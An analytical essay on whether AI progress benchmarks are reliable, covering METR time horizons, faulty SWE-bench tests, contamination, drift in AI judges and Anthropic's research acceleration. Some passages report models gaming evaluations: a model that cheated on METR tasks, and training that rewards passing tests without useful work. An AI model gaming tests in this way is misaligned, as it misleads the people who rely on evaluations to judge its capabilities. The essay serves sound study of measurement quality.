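From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1, about 13 months later, time horizons rose from 8.6 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks, which is 2.2 doublings. On SWE-bench Verified, they rose from 1.2 to 51 minutes, which is 5.4 doublings.

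The uneven times may explain the whole difference. From the easiest issues to those in the 1–4 hour range, the listed time doubles nearly five times, while the contractors' time doubles only twice. If that ratio holds across the whole scale, a doubling time of 70 days in listed time corresponds to about 170 days in contractors' time, slightly slower than the 143 days on METR's own tasks.

This calculation uses only six issues. Some of the error may also come from METR's use of geometric means. The 3.9 minutes is the geometric mean of 1 and 15 minutes, and starting the range at 5 minutes would have given 8.7 minutes.

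The listed times may also be right for the engineer they describe. METR's contractors didn't know the code, and someone who did might well fix in four minutes what takes a contractor half an hour. In that case, 70 days could be a fair doubling time for work measured by how long it takes people who know the project. Familiarity would then save the most time on short issues, the opposite of what Witkin expects.

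The horizons in the maintainer study have the same weakness, because METR based them on the same ranges. METR estimated that the tests overstated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by a factor of about seven. By the rough conversion above, that factor would be only about two in contractors' time.

### Curve fits that favour the strongest models

In a note of March 2026, METR explains that its software used to choose each model's horizon h and steepness β to maximise

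10 × (fit to the results) − β²

The second term penalizes steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. The example below gives two models' success rates on two-hour tasks. Each model's horizon depends on how far from two hours its curve reaches 50%.

| | Success on two-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
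|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Stronger model | 80% | 10 hours | 14 hours |

A shallower curve lowers the horizon of the weaker model, which reaches 50% on tasks shorter than two hours, and raises the horizon of the stronger model, which reaches 50% on longer tasks. The gap between their horizons grows by nearly one doubling.

The real penalty had a smaller effect. When METR removed it on 3 March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and earlier models' horizons changed less. If horizons double every three months, they double eight times in two years, so an error of that size would make the estimated doubling time only about 4% too short.

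The corrected curve can still favour strong models. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, yet its estimated horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve. The fitted curve is therefore shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other models' horizons barely changed in the same test because they are further from the longest tasks in METR's suite.

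METR also tried giving every model the same β. This predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the alternatives did, and it implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6.

Random errors in the human times can cause drift too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where it had no human times, it used researchers' guesses, and it thinks 80% of those fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times will therefore include many whose listed times are too long, just as the top scorers on a test that depends heavily on luck will mostly have been lucky. Weak models fail these tasks whatever their listed length, but strong models' horizons depend on them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January 2026.

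To estimate how much noise in the task times affects the horizons, METR added more random noise, saw how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but didn't substantially change the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain and that it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. In a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which shortened recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

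In April 2026, Lee wrote that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be real or a statistical artifact. Most of METR's alternative methods would reduce the acceleration, since they shorten the newest models' horizons the most. But they can't explain much of the acceleration METR reported in January, because Opus 4.6 didn't exist yet.

### A new set of tasks

Those January results came with a new version of the task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it revised 53 others. It removed or revised tasks mostly because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

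| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Recent progress looks faster on METR's new suite because the measured horizons of earlier models fell and those of later models rose. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. From the first version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. The models were the same, so the difference of 1.2 doublings comes from the change of suite.

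METR changed more than the task suite. It re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, so the old and new trend lines use slightly different sets of models. It also switched the software it uses to run the tests, but when it ran a few models on both systems, it found that the switch accounted for only a small part of the change in results.

The long-run doubling time stayed the same partly because METR kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, models it would have had to rerun with a different scaffold. Their horizons might not have changed much anyway, at least for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could do little except tasks shorter than any METR added. A shift of one doubling also affects the trend less in a series that covers about twelve doublings than in a shorter one. But METR notes that the new long-run series fits a straight line slightly less closely.

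METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when it updated its task suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new trend measures something slightly different. The new estimate lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two-thirds of the new suite was already in the old one.

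METR considers the new suite an improvement, and longer tasks do let strong models show more of what they can do. But the drop from 165 days to 131 reflects the change in tasks, so it isn't evidence that AI progress sped up.

Upgrading the scaffold can have the same effect. Epoch AI made major changes to its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran key models and by default shows only results from the new version, so that new models in a better scaffold aren't compared with old models in a worse one.

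### Faulty tests near the top of the scale

By early 2026, the trend on SWE-bench Verified looked too flat. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either progress in programming had slowed, or there were few unsolved tasks left that a good solution could pass.

OpenAI's audit of 138 difficult tasks points to the second explanation. Its engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of how the code was written, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. For one task in pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests fail any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description.

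These faults affect 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. If no fair attempt can pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score is about 84%, and the best score on the other 418 tasks would have risen from 90% to 97%. The failure rate on those 418 tasks would then have fallen by more than two-thirds during the apparent slowdown.

The number of faulty tasks is fixed, so they can account for a larger share of failures as models improve. When GPT-4o scored 33%, they could account for at most a quarter of its failures. At a score of 80.9%, they could account for about 86% of failures.

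OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. Nobody gave the remaining 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

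The best score was 80.3%, although no model could score much above 70% if every broken task rejected good work. One reason is that some tests let incomplete work pass, which the engineers gave as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining faults would still limit scores to about 75%, so the best model must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the original solutions in training, or the engineers may have been too strict.

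Whatever the faults of SWE-bench Pro, progress looked much faster on it than on SWE-bench Verified. Its best score started at 23.3% and rose by about 7 points a month over eight months, compared with 1 point a month on Verified.

A shortage of hard tasks makes the newest part of a time-horizon trend unstable instead of flat. A model that solves nearly every task doesn't reach a maximum score, because the fitted curve can continue past the longest task. But very few results determine where the curve crosses 50%. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

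### Training towards the benchmark

If a program can grade a task, developers can also use that program to train a model. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces whatever the program passes. This can teach real programming skill, but it can also teach the model to pass tests in ways that aren't useful. A model's training data may also contain a benchmark's tasks or solutions, which researchers call contamination. Either problem could make the trend too steep if it inflates newer models' scores more than older models' scores.

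SWE-bench Verified is clearly contaminated. OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the issue. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the setting around version 4.1.

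GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. That may be true, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved. If earlier models had solved nearly as many, contamination would raise the level without changing the trend much.

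Faulty tests and contamination also push scores in opposite directions, which makes a score near the top hard to interpret. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks. It solved 96% of the 418 fair tasks if all its passes came from them, but only 88% if 31 of its passes came from unfair tasks whose answers it remembered.

Rapid gains probably aren't always due mainly to contamination. Scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, even though contamination seemed less of a problem there. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark partly for that reason. In OpenAI's checks, cases of contamination were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

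METR can test for contamination more directly because most of its tasks are private. When METR excluded the public tasks, only Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell sharply. METR traced almost all of that drop to RE-Bench, a small group of public AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at tasks like these, where the goal is to make something run faster or score higher. If so, the case mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon.

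Private tasks can't rule out that a model has learned to satisfy automatic tests in general, because it would then do better on private tasks with automatic tests too. To detect this, researchers need a standard that the developer didn't train on, such as a maintainer's judgement. If newer models in the maintainer study had become better at passing tests without writing better code, the acceptance share should have fallen. A constant share fits the results best, but the data are too noisy to exclude a considerable fall.

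METR has a similar worry about its finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's index of benchmarks shows models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. Outsiders can't judge this well, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

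In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work inside OpenAI is already growing. This could be because models adapt to graders, but it could also be because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work.

### Scoring rules

A benchmark's results also depend on which successes researchers count. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheated.

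| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. Even at the fastest pace in Time Horizon 1.1, one doubling every 89 days, that is more than a year of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The middle one is especially uncertain because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

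If disputed attempts are more common among newer models, the choice of rule changes the slope as well as the level. The slope could also change if METR became better or worse at finding these attempts. METR looks for them with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

### Judges who change

Software tests apply the same standard each time, but the people or AI models that grade work can change. In the preliminary working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. They analysed reviewers' scores for 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026. The reviewers scored the interviews in batches, roughly every two weeks, for qualities such as delays, interruptions and sound.

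One reviewer scored interviews in every batch. A second joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. The second reviewer was much stricter, with scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much the scores vary from one interview to another.) The average score for a batch was therefore roughly

average score = agent's quality − 0.79 × second reviewer's share of the batch

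In the batch of 10 August, the second reviewer scored 43% of the interviews, which lowered the average by 0.34. The agent had improved by 0.48 since early May, but the average score had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the unadjusted scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment for the reviewers.

The second reviewer gave lower scores for quality but reported fewer critical failures, such as a lost connection. This reviewer's arrival therefore hid improvement in quality and exaggerated the decline in critical failures. The unadjusted rate of critical failures fell by about 1.2 percentage points a month, compared with 0.8 after adjustment.

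Zhang and Esposito could separate differences between the reviewers from changes in the agent because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. They couldn't have detected a drift that both reviewers shared. If both had slowly become more lenient, the agent would have appeared to improve. Applicants' complaints to support about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems, which is some independent evidence that the agent did improve. But the mix of applicants also changed over the summer, which could have affected both the scores and the complaints.

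As Zhang and Esposito point out, a new version of an AI judge is effectively a new reviewer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this with AI models that grade essays. The researchers expected that an update might make a judge stricter or more lenient without changing how well its scores agreed with the reference scores. Strictness changed in all five updates they studied, and agreement clearly changed in four. For Sonnet, agreement improved from version 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. The shifts in strictness had no common direction, even within one company's models, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming that newer judges are stricter.

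A new judge can also be worse at telling good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that researchers replaced the judge Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and graded the same proposals again. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of those originally in the top 30% dropped out of it. With a judge like that, a trend would look nearly flat however much the work improved.

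When a score changes, the score alone doesn't show whether the model or the judge caused it. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests regularly re-grading a fixed set of examples that people have already scored, because only a change in the judge can change those results. The same problem could arise with FrontierCode, which uses a language model to check some of its maintainers' conditions. If Cognition replaced that model and used the replacement to test only new coding models, part of any change in scores could come from the new judge.

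## Does performance on real work improve as fast as benchmark scores?

AI agents succeed much less often on real research work than benchmark results suggest, but it isn't clear that they are also improving more slowly. Three publications from November 2026 drove the dispute about this. Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time-horizon chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that such charts are a very poor guide to performance on real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

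These results conflict less than they appear to, because some are levels, some are trends and one is a change in a trend.

| Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week | Level |
| Time horizons double about every 3.6 months | Trend |
| METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful | Level |
| At an 80% success rate, horizons on real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google | Level |
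| Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months | Trend |
| Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Change in trend |

### METR's longer tasks

METR's previous suite had too few long tasks to measure a horizon of a working week. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the longer tasks in the November update are estimates. Timing several people on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive, but the best models' horizons depend heavily on the longest tasks. If the estimates are all twice the true times, those horizons could be nearly twice too long, while older models' horizons, which depend on shorter tasks, would hardly change. The error would then add almost one doubling to the measured progress.

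The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, isn't evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down, because METR changed the tasks between estimates. Progress looks slightly faster when compared with the four months Newsroom America gives for the original chart, but slower when compared with METR's January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human task times could affect METR's results. METR treats each task's time as exact, even when it comes from only a few successful attempts or, where nobody succeeded, from a rough estimate. The reanalysis included this uncertainty when estimating the horizons and their trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical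 difference between two people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

This supports Kwa and colleagues' view that the slope of the time-horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. It also partly answers Witkin's complaint that METR ignored errors in the human times. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and models would have improved faster than the chart shows. The reanalysis changed only the human times, so it also couldn't detect whether grading had become more lenient towards newer models.

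### Tasks that need judgement

METR also tested models on tasks whose results a program can't easily check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

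These results show a level but not a trend. A score of zero is especially uninformative about progress, because a model could improve a lot and still produce nothing an expert would use. METR's first comparison with human standards, in 2025, had the same problem, because none of the 15 attempts it reviewed was ready to merge. Rating how close each design came to being useful would reveal progress sooner. The philosophy task could also show a trend if METR gave it to later models and judged them by the same standard.

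Progress on work like this may be slower because much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever passes an automatic check. This training is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. However, this argument is based on training methods rather than measured progress, and skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but said much more work was needed.

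### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some failures may be due to faulty tools or ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark results would predict roughly six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates.

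The benchmark side of this comparison is partly a projection from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so projection can't explain most of the gap.

A better explanation is that METR and the companies use different people's working times, since METR's are for people new to the project. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which fits METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. If the companies' estimates are for their own experienced staff, a tenfold correction would leave gaps of only a factor of three or four, which messier tasks or a stricter standard of success could explain. If these differences stayed the same as models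 improved, they would make the estimated level of capability wrong without affecting the doubling time.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work, even within one company, so no single figure describes performance on "real work". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

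### Is the gap widening?

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, would predict. Google published figures for only one period, so the claim depends entirely on OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own summary gives a different impression. Between March and October, success doubled on tasks of two to four hours and more than doubled on tasks of four to eight hours. We can estimate the implied time horizons by treating each range as a single length (2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means) and drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates.

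| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same results imply fast progress at a 50% success rate and very slow progress at 80% because the October curve is shallower. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve suggests they remained unreliable on short ones. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the gap between it and the horizon on real work would roughly double each year at 50% success and grow more than sixfold at 80%.

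The calculated 80% trend is very fragile, because it extends a curve from tasks of more than two hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and the doubling time less than eight months. At 37%, the horizon would have been shorter than in March. Neither difference would change the 50% doubling time by more than about a week. Naam could use OpenAI's monthly results for tasks of various lengths, so his own estimate needn't depend on such a long extrapolation.

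An 80% threshold makes sense for measuring how much a company can rely on its agents, but it also makes the horizon sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a curve as steep as METR's average, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect. But if the share of impossible requests changed between June and October, the measured growth would still be wrong unless the adjustment changed with it.

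Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers some support for Naam. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam's horizons of 9 and 16 minutes are within the 2 to 30 minute range. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, even a modest improvement in its agents should have lengthened the horizon considerably, so slow growth would be surprising. However, the horizon is also hard to measure in this range, because a small error in the success rate can change it a lot.

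Four months is also a short time to measure a trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, we would expect only 1.1 doublings. If the horizons in June and October each had an independent standard error of half a doubling, the gain between them would have a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. No growth would then be only 1.6 standard errors below the expected gain.

The mix of tasks may also have changed. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but researchers at OpenAI choose what to give their agents. As the agents improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same estimated length. Success rates would then understate the improvement, and could stay flat even as the agents did more valuable work.

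The mix of tasks could also have become easier. If staff learn which jobs agents do well, they may stop giving them the others. Suppose that at first 20% of the agents' tasks are monitoring training runs and 80% are writing code for running finished models. At OpenAI's reported success rates for the two kinds of work, the agents succeed on about 36% of tasks overall. If the share of monitoring rises to 40%, success rises to about 47% even though the agents haven't improved.

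OpenAI's figures give good reason to think the mix of tasks changed, but they don't show in which direction. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. Among the heaviest users, it more than doubled. People who increased their use so quickly were probably also giving agents different work. Grouping tasks by estimated length doesn't remove this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

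OpenAI's data therefore provide strong evidence that agents often fail on real research tasks, but they don't establish that progress on real work is much slower than progress on benchmarks. Agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, a comparison that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Unless the tasks became easier, the length of task that agents could complete about 23% of the time more than doubled in those seven months.

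### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

Showing that progress has accelerated requires comparing two slopes, each with its own error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on choices in the analysis.

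When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too fast. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely adapted to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so the competitors' scores could be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that a single jump with Claude Mythos could explain the public models' results without any other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Their results are at the end of the series, where each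 one has a large effect on the slope.

The size of a measured speed-up can also depend on the baseline. Using data since 2023, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied. Two trend lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, partway through METR's baseline period. That baseline may mix slower and faster progress, and comparing the past year only with earlier reasoning models might show a smaller speed-up.

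METR limits its estimate to "well-specified tasks" and has warned that an index of easily checked work may exaggerate the real improvement. But grading errors don't always exaggerate a speed-up in progress. In an invented example, the true rate of progress doubles from 10 to 20 points a year.

| | Earlier progress per year | Later progress per year | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grading error | 10 points | 20 points | 2.0 times |
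| Error grows by 5 points a year throughout | 15 points | 25 points | 1.7 times |
| Error adds half to the progress in each period | 15 points | 30 points | 2.0 times |
| Error starts growing only in the later period | 10 points | 25 points | 2.5 times |

A grading error that grows at a steady rate makes the acceleration look smaller than it is. The error exaggerates the acceleration only if it starts growing faster, for example because the company began training its models more heavily on checkable tasks. To account for all of a 1.9-fold speed-up, the error would have to inflate measured progress by 90% in the later period and not at all in the earlier one.

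The index could also be accurate for checkable tasks and still be a poor measure of research judgement. METR has judgement tasks, but their results don't yet show a trend.

### Assistance and independent work

Naam's figures and METR's Anthropic report can both be right, because they measure different uses of AI. OpenAI's success rates are for agents working alone. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR says Anthropic told it that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An agent that often fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. If the researcher does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the average time is about 2 hours 7 minutes.

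That saving is far too small to explain the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express says that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these estimates hard to interpret.

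Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a large gain in productivity might only double the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. In her simple model, AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to contribute three times as much for total growth to double:

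0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but 1.5 + 0.5 = 2

If better methods had contributed two-thirds of the growth, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Finding better methods also requires computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it without more computing power requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for two to three times the research output, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

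Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12. The match is only weak evidence, because different assumptions about the importance of computing power would change her figure substantially. Her calculation does show that the two numbers can both be right, because a twelvefold gain in what researchers can do, even if real, doesn't mean that models improve twelve times as fast.

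METR and Naam also disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, although it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their finding could be compatible with METR's view on training compute if the money went on other things, such as staff or experiments. But AI would then account for less of the acceleration, and Imas and Garicano's analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

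### The threshold and the missing evidence

The difference between slightly less than double and slightly more matters because of a threshold Anthropic has set for itself. According to Cotra, the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase plausibly be due to AI. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met both conditions. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

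Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

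METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The benchmark index's main estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the index can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.6. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore more definite than the index can support.

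Anthropic's redactions leave outsiders little to check. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the dispute. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know exactly how much. He defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

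Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the public version leaves out too much, and reports that Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company for access. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models. McCandlish says METR reached its conclusions with complete independence, and that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is improving.

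## How do errors in level and in trend change a forecast date?

An error in the level moves a forecast date by the same amount however far away the target is. An error in the trend stretches the whole wait, so it does more damage to distant forecasts. Both results come from one formula. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, then

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

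The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. The table starts from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considered reliable on its older tasks. It uses two doubling times: 3.6 months, reported in November 2026, and 7 months, from METR's original series.

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
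| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

Choosing the slower trend adds about one year to the first forecast and two years to the second.

Now suppose the trend is right but every horizon is too long by a factor k. The models are further behind than they seem, and the forecast date slips by

delay = doubling time × log₂ k

The target doesn't appear in this formula, so the delay is the same for a month-long task as for a year-long one.

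| Overstatement of the horizon | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 7 times (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the maintainer study) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |

METR used this reasoning when it announced its first time-horizon results in March 2025. It said that even a tenfold error in its measurements would change the arrival date by only around 2 years. Even Naam accepts the arithmetic, noting that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

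How much a two-year error matters depends on the length of the forecast. In 2025 METR expected AI to manage month-long tasks in a little under five years. At the faster pace, a tenfold overstatement adds only 12 months, but that doubles the 12-month wait for AI to manage tasks that take a working month.

The choice of trend can still matter more than an error in level. METR found that fitting the line only to 2024 and 2025 data brought the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years, more than a tenfold error in every horizon would shift it. An error in level would have to be nearly 100-fold to delay the working-year forecast as much as changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months does.

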